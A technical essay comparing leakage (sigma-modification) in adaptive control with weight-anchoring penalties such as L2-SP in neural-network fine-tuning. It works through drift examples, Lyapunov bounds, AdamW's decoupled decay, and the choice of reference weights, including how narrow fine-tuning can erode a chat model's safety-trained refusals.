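# Weight anchoring in neural fine-tuning compared with leakage in adaptive control

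## Parameter drift, leakage and fine-tuning

Leakage is a term that control engineers add to an adaptive controller's learning rule. It pulls the controller's parameters back toward values the engineers chose beforehand, so that noise and disturbances cannot make them drift ever further away. Weight anchoring, a machine learning technique, uses nearly the same formula. While a neural network learns a new task, an extra term pulls its weights back toward those of an earlier version. Engineers have used leakage since the 1980s and know a good deal about its guarantees and drawbacks. The comparison is useful because people who anchor a network usually want to preserve its behavior, but the formula only keeps its weights near their earlier values.

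### Adaptive laws

A controller measures a system and computes inputs that steer it toward a target. An autopilot, for instance, reads an aircraft's pitch rate and moves the elevators. Most controllers have fixed settings, which engineers work out from a model of the system. An adaptive controller changes its settings while it runs, which helps when the model is poor or the system changes, as an aircraft does when it loses part of a wing. NASA and Boeing worked on neural-network controllers of this kind from 1999 to 2009 and flew them on a modified F-15B (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*).

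The adjustable settings are the controller's parameters, and the rule that changes them is its adaptive law. The simplest example is an estimator with one unknown number. A system multiplies its input u by an unknown constant θ∗, and a disturbance d adds to the result:

y = θ∗u + d

The estimator holds a current guess, θ. It predicts the output θu, compares this with the measured output y, and corrects the guess at the rate

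dθ/dt = u(y − θu)

If the prediction is too low while u is positive, the guess θ rises. The correction is proportional to both the error and the input, because a large input gives more information about θ∗ than a small one. A general adaptive law multiplies the right-hand side by an adjustable gain, which is 1 here. The rule is continuous-time gradient descent on the squared prediction error.

### Why parameters drift

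An adaptive law adds up corrections, so it acts as an integrator. *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that the parameters therefore drift if the product of the signals and the disturbance does not average out to zero. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) compares this drift with wind-up, a familiar fault of ordinary controllers with an integrator, in which an error that the controller cannot remove accumulates without limit.

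Informative data limit the sum. When u is large, a wrong θ produces a large prediction error, which pushes θ back. When u is small, θ can be far off while the prediction remains almost right, so very little corrects θ and the disturbance determines where it goes. This slow movement in directions that the data do not constrain is called parameter drift.

With two or more parameters, the estimates can drift even under a strong input. In *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, Hovd and Bitmead simulated a system with two unknown parameters, a and b, and a constant input. A constant input reveals only the system's steady gain, b/(1 + a), so every pair of values along a straight line fits the data equally well. The true value of both parameters was 0.7. The estimates started at a = 2 and b = 6, moved quickly to the line, and then drifted along it because of measurement noise, while the gain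 they implied stayed close to correct.

In control theory, an input is persistently exciting if, over every time window of some fixed length, it varies enough to carry information about every direction in parameter space. Such an input rules out parameter drift because it provides corrective feedback on all the parameters. Without it, some of them merely accumulate noise.

A controller that works well can remove the excitation that its adaptation depends on. In *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026) clamped a half-metre aluminium beam at one end and shook it at 20 hertz, while a second shaker under adaptive control worked to cancel the vibration. Once the controller had nearly stilled the tip, the measurements carried little information, but the adaptive law kept updating and the suppression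 got worse again. Their computer simulation used added noise and very light damping to provoke drift, so it alone would prove little about practice, though the physical beam behaved the same way. They propose freezing the parameters once a running average of the vibration falls below a threshold.

### Bursting

Drift can continue for a long time without visible effect, since the outputs stay close to correct until the parameters reach values that lead the controller to issue bad commands. Hovd and Bitmead describe the typical sequence. The estimates approach a region where the model is uncontrollable, meaning that the input can no longer steer the modelled system. The controller responds with violent inputs, and the real system, which is still controllable, swings violently too, which is called bursting. The large swings provide informative data, so the adaptive law soon moves the parameters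 back to reasonable values. Then the signals settle, the information disappears and the drift begins again.

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, counts bursting among the failures that the field had to explain before engineers could trust adaptive control. Emami and colleagues describe a related danger in neural-network controllers, whose weights can drift to very large values without persistent excitation, causing the controller to overreact to small errors.

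Before a burst, good performance on the current inputs is no evidence that the parameters are sound. In the two-parameter example, an engineer who checked the steady gain would have found nothing wrong at any point along the line.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions or more. Its developers first pretrain it, adjusting the weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well. Then they fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to follow instructions, to refuse dangerous requests (part of what developers call safety training) or to do specialist work. In both stages, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs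 are on some examples, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The estimator above follows the same principle with a single weight.

Fine-tuning data are often narrow. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a chat model on claims letters. The letters contain no requests for help with building a bomb, so the loss hardly depends on how the model would answer one. But the weights that produce its refusals also help produce the letters, so they move during fine-tuning, and nothing in the data corrects the refusals if they change. An adaptive law running on uninformative data has a similar problem, and practitioners use a similar remedy. They add an anchor penalty, which grows with the square of the displacement, the distance between the current weights and a fixed set of reference weights, θ0. The reference weights are usually those of the pretrained or safety-trained model.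 *Regret Analysis* (2025), a work on adaptive control and online learning, points out that leakage toward zero is the same type of term that gradient descent produces when the loss includes a penalty on the squared size of the parameters.

The similarity of the equations suggests that the remedy may carry over to the weights in fine-tuning, but it is harder to extend to the network's behaviour. In the simple estimator the prediction is θu, so an error in θ changes the output by that error times u, and bounding the parameters and the inputs also bounds the outputs. A neural network has no such simple factor between weights and outputs. A small change to the weights in one direction might alter its answers a great deal, while a large change in another direction might not alter them at all.

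A controller may run for years, and the classic theory concerns its behavior as time goes to infinity, while a fine-tuning run stops after a set number of steps. The nominal values in a controller are often zero or a rough guess, whereas the reference weights in fine-tuning belong to a model that already works, which ought to make them a better target.

### A drifting estimate, worked through

A scalar example makes the mechanism exact. Let the true parameter be θ∗ = 1, and let the estimate also start at 1, so that at the outset there is nothing to learn. The input and the disturbance are

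u = (1 + t)^(−1/2)

d = (5/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4) − (1 + t)^(−1/2)

The input u and the disturbance d both fade to zero. The measured output is y = θ∗u + d, and since the two terms in (1 + t)^(−1/2) cancel, y = (5/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4). The adaptive law then produces the estimate θ = (1 + t)^(1/4), which can be checked by substitution. Multiplying this θ by u gives the prediction (1 + t)^(−1/4), so the prediction error is (1/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4). Multiplying the error by u gives (1/4)(1 + t)^(−3/4), which is the rate at which (1 + t)^(1/4) grows.

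So the estimate grows without limit, even though it started at the true value and the disturbance fades to zero. At t = 9,999 the estimate is 10, ten times the true value, while the prediction error is only 0.025 and still shrinking. This happens because the input fades faster than the disturbance. At that time the disturbance is 0.115 and the input is only 0.01, so the output is almost entirely disturbance. The law can reduce the error only by raising θ, and because u is so small, it has to raise θ a lot.

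Leakage adds one term to the law:

dθ/dt = u(y − θu) − σ(θ − θ0)

With leakage σ = 0.01 and θ0 = 1, the estimate still climbs to about 2.5 near t = 100. Leakage then pulls it back to about 1.11 by t = 9,999, and it continues to fall toward 1.

### Deriving the leakage bound

The same argument works for any number of parameters and any bounded disturbance. Let θ, θ∗, θ0 and u now be vectors, so that the system is y = θ∗·u + d, and let the disturbance never exceed d_max in size. The proof follows a single quantity,

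V = ½|θ − θ∗|²

which is half the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. (Quantities that serve this purpose in stability proofs are Lyapunov functions, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.) Write z = u·(θ − θ∗) for the part of the prediction error that comes from wrong parameters. Differentiating V and substituting the adaptive law gives

dV/dt = −z² + zd − σ(θ − θ∗)·(θ − θ0)

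Completing the square in the first two terms, −z² + zd, gives −(z − d/2)² + d²/4, which is at most d²/4 for every z.

For the last term, split θ − θ0 into (θ − θ∗) + (θ∗ − θ0). The first piece contributes −σ|θ − θ∗|², which pulls the estimate toward the truth. The second contributes −σ(θ − θ∗)·(θ∗ − θ0), which can push either way, but by the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b² it is no larger than ½σ|θ − θ∗|² + ½σ|θ∗ − θ0|². Half of the helpful pull therefore survives, and since ½σ|θ − θ∗|² is just σV,

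dV/dt ≤ −σV + ½σ|θ∗ − θ0|² + ¼d_max²

Whenever V is large enough for the first term to outweigh the other two, V must fall. It therefore ends up no higher than the level at which they balance. Doubling that level gives the result:

|θ − θ∗|² is ultimately at most |θ∗ − θ0|² + d_max²/(2σ)

The bound does not depend on the input u, so it holds without persistent excitation, even for the uninformative data that cause drift. If the initial estimation error exceeds the bound, the excess decays over a time of order 1/σ, which can be long when leakage is weak.

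The second term, d_max²/(2σ), limits how far the disturbance can keep the estimate from the true value, and it shrinks as leakage gets stronger. In the scalar example, d_max is about 0.39, so with σ = 0.01 the term is about 7.6. The first term is zero because θ0 equals θ∗. The bound on the error is therefore nearly 2.8, while the largest error that occurs is about 1.5.

The first term, |θ∗ − θ0|², is the squared distance from the nominal values to the true ones, and no choice of σ reduces it. It is also the squared error of an estimator that stays at θ0, so however strong the leakage, the bound never guarantees more accuracy than not learning at all. The estimator may do much better in practice when the data are good, but that improvement comes from the term −z², which the proof drops so that the bound holds for every possible input. In *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law*, Blažič, Matko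 and Škrjanc (2008) prove a theorem for a complete adaptive controller with a variant of leakage. Their bound has the same two components: a disturbance divided by the leakage strength, and the distance between the prior guess and the true parameters.

Calme, Salley and colleagues (2026), in *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform*, separate the bound on the parameters from the performance of the system even more plainly. They built a controller for a rig that steers the direction of a rocket's thrust, with a small neural network that adapts during operation. They show that with leakage toward zero, the size of the weights is ultimately at most a constant divided by the leakage strength, so stronger leakage tightens the bound. This bound holds however badly the rig follows its target, because their law caps the influence of the tracking error. Their separate argument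 about tracking requires small leakage and works best as leakage goes to zero.

### What stronger leakage costs

The formula for the bound improves steadily as σ increases, which makes it a poor guide to choosing σ. The cost appears in a case that the bound treats as easy. Take the scalar estimator again, with a constant input and no disturbance at all. Without leakage it would find θ∗ exactly. With leakage it settles where the two pulls cancel, at

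θ = (u²θ∗ + σθ0)/(u² + σ)

This is a weighted average of the true value and the nominal value. With σ = 0.01 and an input of 1, the estimate ends up one per cent of the way from the true value to θ0. With an input of 0.1 it ends up halfway, and with an input of 0.01 it ends up 99 per cent of the way. The same σ can therefore barely affect the estimate or dominate it, depending on the strength of the data. Blažič and colleagues point out more generally that if all the signals grow by some factor, the learning term grows by the square of that factor, while ordinary leakage does not change. Their variant multiplies the leakage by the squared size of the signals, which keeps the two terms in proportion.

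The drift example above makes leakage look better than it is because θ0 is correct there, so the pull toward it does no harm. Many designers set θ0 to zero instead, and the estimate at t = 9,999 is then about 0.12 rather than 1.11. This estimate is bounded but nearly 90 per cent below the true value of 1.

Volyanskyy, Haddad and Calise (2008), in *A New Neuroadaptive Control Architecture for Nonlinear Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, find that leakage does the most damage when the controller's error is small, because the learning term is then small too and leakage dominates the update. Leakage then drives the parameters to θ0, and if θ0 is a poor approximation of the truth, the error can grow again. A small error usually means that the parameters are good, so leakage undoes successful learning. Blažič and colleagues use the term "forgetting" for the extreme case, in which the input vanishes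 and only the leakage term remains. Hovd and Bitmead remark that the nominal values would need "a good portion of luck" to describe the system accurately, and they propose applying leakage only in directions about which the data provide no information.

When Emami and colleagues raised σ in simulations of a fixed-wing aircraft's flight controller, the network's weights became smaller on average, but the tracking and estimation errors both rose. In their basic design, both errors were larger with leakage than with the unmodified adaptive law. When they enlarged the network to 70 neurons, the unmodified weights drifted and did not converge, and leakage improved both tracking and estimation. Leakage therefore always has a drawback, but it helps only if the weights would otherwise have drifted. On the thrust-vectoring rig, Calme and colleagues found that adaptation cut their measure of accumulated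 tracking error by 10 per cent. Very strong leakage would forfeit most of that gain by holding the weights near zero.

One response is e-modification, which replaces the constant σ with a quantity proportional to the size of the error, so the pull weakens as the error shrinks. It produced lower errors than ordinary leakage in the aircraft simulation, but Volyanskyy and colleagues note that it still depends on a guessed θ0.

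### Leakage among the remedies for drift

Control engineers usually call this form of leakage sigma-modification, and Emami and colleagues credit it to Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic. Their 1984 paper, *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, lists parameter drift as one of five mechanisms that can destabilise an adaptive controller, and gives conditions under which a modified controller avoids all five. Two long-standing alternatives to leakage are projection, which keeps the parameters inside a region the designer fixes in advance, and a dead zone, which switches adaptation off whenever the error is below a threshold.

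In *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) rank three ways of modifying the adaptive law (projection, dead zones and leakage) by what the designer must know beforehand. Projection requires a known bound on the true parameters, and a dead zone alone guarantees robustness only for limited disturbances and starting conditions. Of the three, only leakage works without a known bound on the parameters. This is also an advantage in fine-tuning, since developers rarely know in advance how far the weights must move to learn a new task.

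Karafyllis and Krstic's own experiment is less favourable to leakage. They simulated a simple unstable system under an adaptive controller, with and without leakage. Under a steady oscillating disturbance, the parameters drifted when there was no leakage. Leakage of strength 0.2 stopped the drift, but the system did not settle close to its target, even when they removed the disturbance. Without leakage, the same controller handled the undisturbed case well. They were presenting a competing controller, which combines a dead zone with other devices, and they report only one leakage strength. Weaker leakage might have left the system closer to its target. Still, the undisturbed run isolates the harm leakage does, since there was no disturbance for it to guard against.

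## Writing the weight penalty as a leakage term

An anchor penalty changes the loss, while leakage changes the rule for updating the parameters. To compare them, one has to work out which update rule the penalty produces. Let L(θ) be the loss on the fine-tuning data. With an anchor penalty of strength λ, training minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ0|²

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The penalty's own gradient is λ(θ − θ0). Plain gradient descent multiplies the total gradient by a small number α, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights:

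θ ← θ − α∇L(θ) − αλ(θ − θ0)

An adaptive law runs in continuous time, but a computer carries it out in short steps. Over a step of length α, the one-parameter estimator with leakage makes the update

θ ← θ + αu(y − θu) − ασ(θ − θ0)

The loss for this estimator is half the squared prediction error, ½(y − θu)², and its gradient is −u(y − θu). The two updates are therefore identical, with λ in place of σ and the learning rate as the time step. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) uses the penalty's usual name, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), and notes that it becomes ordinary weight decay when θ0 is zero.

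Each step moves the weights a fraction αλ of the way back to θ0, in addition to the update from the loss gradient. Hovd and Bitmead write their directional leakage in the same form, with each step covering a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to chosen reference values in the uninformative directions. Leakage takes effect over a time of order 1/σ, which in fine-tuning becomes 1/(αλ) steps. With α = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, that is 100,000 steps, more than many fine-tuning runs last.

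The resemblance has a historical basis. *Regret Analysis* traces adaptive control of this type to Whitaker, who tuned a controller by gradient descent while it ran, and notes that Widrow and Hoff trained a pattern classifier by gradient descent a year later.

### Other remedies with counterparts

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) matches three remedies for drift in adaptive control with machine learning techniques. Sigma-modification corresponds to L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the parameters. The dead zone corresponds to early stopping. Projection corresponds to projected gradient descent, which moves the parameters to the nearest point of an allowed region whenever a step takes them outside it.

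The first and third matches are close to exact, but the second, between a dead zone and early stopping, is looser. Both prevent the parameters from fitting noise, but a dead zone only suspends adaptation, which resumes if the error on the current data grows. Early stopping ends training for good, usually when the loss on held-out data rises.

Leakage and projection are also related. Tian and colleagues show that a pull toward θ0 has the same effect as projection onto a ball around θ0 if, at each step, αλ is zero inside the ball and just large enough outside it to bring the weights back to the surface. An ordinary anchor penalty keeps λ fixed, so it pulls on the weights even when they have barely moved. *Regret Analysis* uses an intermediate form of leakage, which has constant strength but acts only when the estimate leaves a region known to contain the true parameters.

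In Gaudio and colleagues' comparison, leakage pulls the weights toward zero. A change of variable extends the comparison to other reference weights θ0. If δ = θ − θ0 is the displacement, leakage of θ toward θ0 is leakage of δ toward zero. In practice, though, a network with all its weights at zero has learned nothing, so weight decay toward zero gradually erases what the network learned in pretraining, whereas a pull toward the pretrained weights tends to undo the fine-tuning.

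### Why the optimizer matters

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. The standard optimizer for pretraining them is AdamW, according to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026). AdamW is a variant of the optimizer Adam that handles a weight penalty differently.

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then divides one by the square root of the other, so that each weight's step depends little on the overall scale of its gradients. With the penalty inside the gradient, the update is

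g = ∇L(θ) + λ(θ − θ0)

θ ← θ − αm/(√v + ε)

where Adam computes m and v from g, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training.) The division applies to the penalty as well as to the loss gradient. A decoupled pull leaves the penalty out of g and applies it separately:

g = ∇L(θ)

θ ← θ − αm/(√v + ε) − αλ(θ − θ0)

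*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced this separation for decay toward zero, and the W in AdamW refers to it. The paper proves that for plain gradient descent the two versions take identical steps once λ is rescaled by the learning rate, but that for an optimizer like Adam no λ makes them identical. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds that the equivalence fails even for gradient descent with momentum, which steps along an average of past gradients.

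The difference can be large. If a weight lies 0.1 from its reference value, with α = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the penalty's gradient is 0.001. When the loss gradient on this weight fluctuates around zero with a typical size of 1, Adam divides by about 1, so a penalty inside the gradient moves the weight back by one millionth per step on average. When the typical size is 0.01, Adam divides by about 0.01 and the average pull is a hundred times stronger. When the loss gradient is exactly zero, only the penalty remains, m and √v are equal, and the weight moves back by the full learning rate, 0.001 per step. In this last case, doubling the distance or halving λ would not change the pull. A decoupled pull is one millionth per step in all three cases and, like leakage, is proportional to the distance.

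Adam's rescaling also affects drift. A weight whose loss gradient is pure noise still takes steps comparable to the learning rate, however small the noise, because Adam divides the noise by its own typical size. After 10,000 such steps with α = 0.001, the weight will typically have drifted about 0.1. Under plain gradient descent with noise of size 0.01, it would have drifted about 0.001. Weights that the data barely constrain can therefore drift much further under Adam, leaving more drift for an anchor to counteract.

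A penalty inside the gradient pulls hardest on exactly these weights, so it resembles directional leakage. This might be an advantage for anchoring. Loshchilov and Hutter found that such a penalty did not improve Adam's results, while decoupled decay cut the test error by 15 per cent in relative terms. However, they tested decay toward zero in image classifiers trained from scratch, so their experiments do not settle which version is better for anchoring. For the comparison with control theory, the decoupled pull has the advantage that it keeps the leakage equation intact.

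With Adam, a decoupled pull toward θ0 is not the gradient of the plain anchor penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if Adam's divisors stayed fixed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to a penalty that multiplies each weight's squared size by that weight's divisor. The same algebra holds for distance from θ0, so the penalty for moving a given distance would be larger for weights with large gradients.

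Control engineers use both arrangements. Calme and colleagues multiply the learning term and the leakage by the same set of gains, one for each weight in their small network, so weights with larger gains both learn and leak faster. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, apply the gain only to the learning term. If the gains are constant, the choice only rescales σ for each parameter. Adam's divisors act as gains that change at every step, so no fixed rescaling of σ converts one arrangement into the other.

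Values of λ from different sources may not be comparable. Loshchilov and Hutter do not multiply the decoupled pull by the learning rate, but Tian and colleagues do. With α = 0.001, a λ of 0.01 removes 1 per cent of the displacement per step under the first convention and 0.001 per cent under the second.

### What corresponds to what

The table extends the comparison from the update rule to the quantities around it.

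| Adaptive control | Fine-tuning | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal parameters θ0 | Reference weights θ0 | Exact in the equation, though the reference weights belong to a working model |
| Leakage strength σ | Penalty strength λ | Exact for plain gradient descent; with Adam, only a decoupled pull stays proportional to distance |
| Disturbance d | Noise from random batches of examples, and wrong labels | Loose, since nobody knows a bound in advance |
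| Persistent excitation | Variety in the fine-tuning data | Loose, since narrow data leave many directions unconstrained |
| Tracking error | Loss on the fine-tuning data | Partial, since this loss omits behaviour that the data do not cover |
| True parameters θ∗ | None | Many different weights give the same outputs |
| Plant (the system under control) | None in ordinary fine-tuning | The model's outputs do not affect its next training example |

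Leakage and weight anchoring can both leave some error uncorrected. Karafyllis and Krstic analyse a plant with one unknown parameter, whose true value is 3 in their simulations, under a controller with leakage toward zero. Their formula for the resting points puts the plant about 0.31 from its target, even with no disturbance. The plant cannot rest on the target because only the tracking error pushes the parameter estimate up, while leakage constantly pulls it down. An anchored network similarly comes to rest where ∇L = −λ(θ − θ0). If its weights have moved from θ0, the loss gradient there is not zero, so some of the fine-tuning task remains unlearned.

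The missing θ∗ is a more serious gap. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so even a perfectly trained network has many equivalent sets of weights. Adaptive controllers can also work without finding their true parameters, as Gaudio and colleagues note, but a control theorist can assume that a true set exists and measure distance from it.

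One could let θ∗ be the weights nearest θ0 that fit the fine-tuning data, which is a natural choice in a linear model. *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinear Adaptive Control and Prediction* (Boffi and Slotine, 2019) proves that when many parameter values give perfect tracking, the standard adaptive law converges to those with the smallest norm. By the same reasoning, a linear model that starts from θ0 instead of zero and trains on noise-free data reaches the solution nearest θ0 without any penalty, but this is not guaranteed for a deep network.

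Fine-tuning has no plant, which is partly an advantage. *Regret Analysis* points out that in an adaptive controller the inputs to the learning rule depend on earlier parameter estimates, so a bad estimate can destabilise the system that supplies the data. In ordinary fine-tuning the examples are fixed beforehand, which rules out bursting, but also the recovery that follows a burst. In reinforcement learning, however, developers train the model on its own outputs, which creates a kind of feedback loop.

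### The step of the proof that fails

The leakage bound for the linear estimator limited its distance from θ∗. To see whether the proof carries over, suppose that some weights θ∗ minimise the fine-tuning loss, and follow the same quantity, V = ½|θ − θ∗|². Under gradient descent in continuous time with an anchor penalty,

dV/dt = −(θ − θ∗)·∇L(θ) − λ(θ − θ∗)·(θ − θ0)

The second term is the leakage term from before, and the same inequality applies to it. The first is the error term. For the linear estimator without a disturbance, it is the −z² from the earlier proof, which can only reduce V.

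This helpful sign depends on the output being linear in the parameters. The output error and the gradient are then both proportional to the parameter error, which makes the error term the negative of a square. A convex (bowl-shaped) loss also guarantees that the error term is never positive, since the gradient always points uphill from the minimum. The proofs for online learning in *Regret Analysis* use the same property. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex, so the error term can have either sign.

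The error term can have the wrong sign even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input first by a and then by b, and the task is to reproduce an input of 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights a = b = 1 solve the task and can serve as θ∗. If training starts without a penalty at a = b = −0.5, the error term there is +1.125, which increases V. Gradient descent continues to a = b = −1, which solves the task equally well. The loss falls from 0.28 to zero while V rises from 2.25 to 4. Choosing a = b = −1 as θ∗ would make the proof work for this starting point, but it would then fail for a start at a = b = 0.5. A version restricted to weights near θ0 might hold if the loss happens to be convex there, but the original bound holds from any starting point.

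Control theorists have met the same obstacle. Boffi and Slotine describe general solutions for nonlinear parameters as elusive, and they prove their own nonlinear results under conditions that restore the sign. One such condition holds when the output is a monotonic function of a single weighted sum of the parameters. A typical artificial neuron satisfies this condition on its own, but a network with hidden layers generally does not. They also warn that adding an explicit regularization term to an adaptive controller can harm its stability and performance, so even control theorists need a separate proof that a familiar-looking penalty is safe to add.

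A full controller relies on linearity a second time. In Karafyllis and Krstic's proof, the parameter error disturbs the plant, which adds a term of unknown sign to the derivative of their Lyapunov function. They choose the adaptive law to add the same term with the opposite sign, which cancels it. Fine-tuning has no plant, so it does not need this cancellation, but the sign of the error term remains a problem.

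Nobody can measure that sign during fine-tuning, because θ∗ is unknown. Tian and colleagues instead compute a related quantity, the product of the gradient with the displacement from θ0, separately for each layer at every step. A positive product means the loss itself would fall if the layer moved back toward its reference weights, and their method applies the pull only then. A negative product means moving further away still reduces the loss, so they leave the layer free.

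Without the helpful sign, the proof no longer bounds the distance from θ∗, so it no longer guarantees that the weights end up near a good solution. It can still bound the distance from θ0 if the loss gradient is limited in size, regardless of its direction, much as Calme and colleagues could bound their controller's weights by capping the influence of the tracking error.

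## Choosing the reference weights for one update or many

A bound on the distance from θ0 is only as useful as θ0 itself. Developers can choose among at least five sets of reference weights, and the anchor penalty has the same formula for all of them. (A checkpoint, in the table below, is a saved copy of a model's weights.)

| Reference weights | What the pull favours | What it works against |
|---|---|---|
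| Zero (ordinary weight decay) | Small weights | Everything the network has learned |
| The random initialization | Readiness to learn new tasks | Everything the network has learned |
| The pretrained weights | General abilities from pretraining | Later instruction and safety training |
| The safety-trained checkpoint | The model's behaviour after safety training, flaws included | New tasks that need large changes |
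| The last deployed version | Recent behaviour, including damage from earlier updates | Abrupt change, but not slow drift |

A chat model's pretrained weights are easy to confuse with its safety-trained checkpoint. Researchers tested L2-SP on image classifiers that were fine-tuned directly from their pretrained weights, so "pretrained" and "starting point" meant the same thing. A chat model goes through safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning, so anchoring it to its pretrained weights pulls it back toward its state before safety training, from the first step of fine-tuning.

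In directions that the fine-tuning data do not constrain, only the pull acts, and each step removes a fraction αλ of the displacement that safety training produced. With α = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, as in the earlier example, this removes about 10 per cent of the displacement in 10,000 steps and 63 per cent in 100,000. With the insurer's claims letters, nothing in the training loss would keep the model from losing refusals. The arithmetic does not show how many refusals disappear with the first 10 per cent. If the safety-trained checkpoint is the reference instead, the pull is zero at the start and later opposes any movement away from that checkpoint.

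### L2-SP and the starting point

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended L2-SP as the standard penalty for fine-tuning. They thought the usual practice was inconsistent because developers started from pretrained weights, which were useful, and then applied weight decay, which pulls the network away from them. L2-SP instead pulls the weights toward their pretrained values in every layer except the last, which assigns the final categories. A new task has new categories, so the last layer has no pretrained counterpart. It starts from random values and keeps ordinary weight decay.

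They also tried four variants. Like elastic weight consolidation (EWC), L2-SP-Fisher holds each weight more firmly the higher its Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to that weight. L1-SP penalizes the absolute distance from the reference weights instead of the squared distance, which tends to leave some weights exactly at their reference values. Group-Lasso-SP tends to leave whole groups of weights at their reference values, and the last variant adds Fisher information to the group penalty.

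Li and colleagues used ResNet, a standard image-classification network, pretrained on ImageNet (photographs of objects) or Places 365 (photographs of scenes). They fine-tuned it to recognise indoor scenes, dog breeds, and general objects (with 30 or 60 training images per category). Afterwards they reattached the original last layer and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on its original task. The table gives new-task accuracy in per cent and the loss on the original task in percentage points.

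| New task | Accuracy, decay toward zero | Accuracy, L2-SP | Original-task loss, decay toward zero | Original-task loss, L2-SP | Original-task loss, L2-SP-Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 30 images each | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Objects, 60 images each | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

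L2-SP improved accuracy on every new task, and on general objects it helped more with fewer training images. Using Fisher information did not improve results on the new tasks any further, though it slightly reduced the loss on the original ones. The L1 and group variants did worse. Their gradients jump at the reference weights, where training starts, and the optimizer handled this badly.

For anchoring, the drop in accuracy on the original task matters most, because it measures behaviour. Pulling the weights toward the reference reduced that drop by at least two thirds in every case, compared with decay toward zero. That decay may itself have done harm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the anchor. Accuracy is also averaged over many images, and an average can stay high when a rare behaviour is lost. A chat model, for example, could keep a good average score on general questions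 but stop refusing a dangerous request.

Li and colleagues also work out where L2-SP leaves the weights if the fine-tuning loss is roughly quadratic. In a direction where the loss has curvature h and its minimum lies at θ∗, the weights come to rest at

θ = (hθ∗ + λθ0)/(h + λ)

This is the weighted average from the leakage example, with the curvature h in place of u².

The starting weights matter as well as the reference weights. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Grachten and Chacón, who penalized distance from the pretrained weights but started training from random ones. The results resembled those of training from scratch. With a convex loss, both starting points would lead to the same solution. In a deep network, the penalty was apparently too weak to bring the weights to the region where the pretrained model worked.

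### Decay toward the random initialization

*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) anchors a network to its random initial weights to preserve its ability to learn. Networks trained on a long series of tasks often become slower to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Newly initialized networks learn quickly, so the method, L2 Init, pulls the weights back toward their initial values. The current loss counteracts this pull on the weights it depends on, while the others drift back and become available for the next task. L2 Init thus deliberately uses the forgetting that control engineers regard as a defect of leakage.

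Kumar and colleagues tested small networks on five series of image-classification tasks. One series had 500 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. Another had 50 tasks, each with new random labels for the same 1,200 digits. The researchers measured accuracy during training on each task, which shows how quickly the network learns. L2 Init was among the three best methods on all five series. Decay toward zero kept the network able to learn on two series but did poorly on the other three.

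They suggest that decay toward zero makes the network's internal features more redundant, whereas random initial weights are varied. However, they stress that the causes of plasticity loss remain unclear. In another test, performance was much worse when they drew a new random reference at every step instead of keeping the initial weights. These draws average out to zero, so this variant amounts to noisy decay toward zero.

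The study did not address forgetting of earlier tasks. A language model with its random initial weights produces gibberish, so a strong pull toward those weights would destroy the behaviour that most people use an anchor to keep.

### A year of weekly updates

Many deployed models are updated repeatedly, so developers must decide whether the reference should move with each update. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model every week, and each update moves the weights by 0.1 per cent of the norm of the reference weights. If all 52 updates in a year point in the same direction, they add up to 5.2 per cent. If their directions are random, they are nearly perpendicular to each other, because random directions almost always are in a space with billions of dimensions. The squares of the distances then add, as in Pythagoras' theorem, giving a total of √52 × 0.1, or about 0.7 per cent.

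Real updates probably fall between these cases. Noise from random batches of examples pushes the weights in many directions, while a lasting feature of the data, such as customers always preferring the more compliant answer, pushes them the same way every week. A company that compares each version only with the previous one will measure a change of 0.1 per cent whether or not the changes accumulate. To detect accumulation, it has to measure the distance from a fixed checkpoint.

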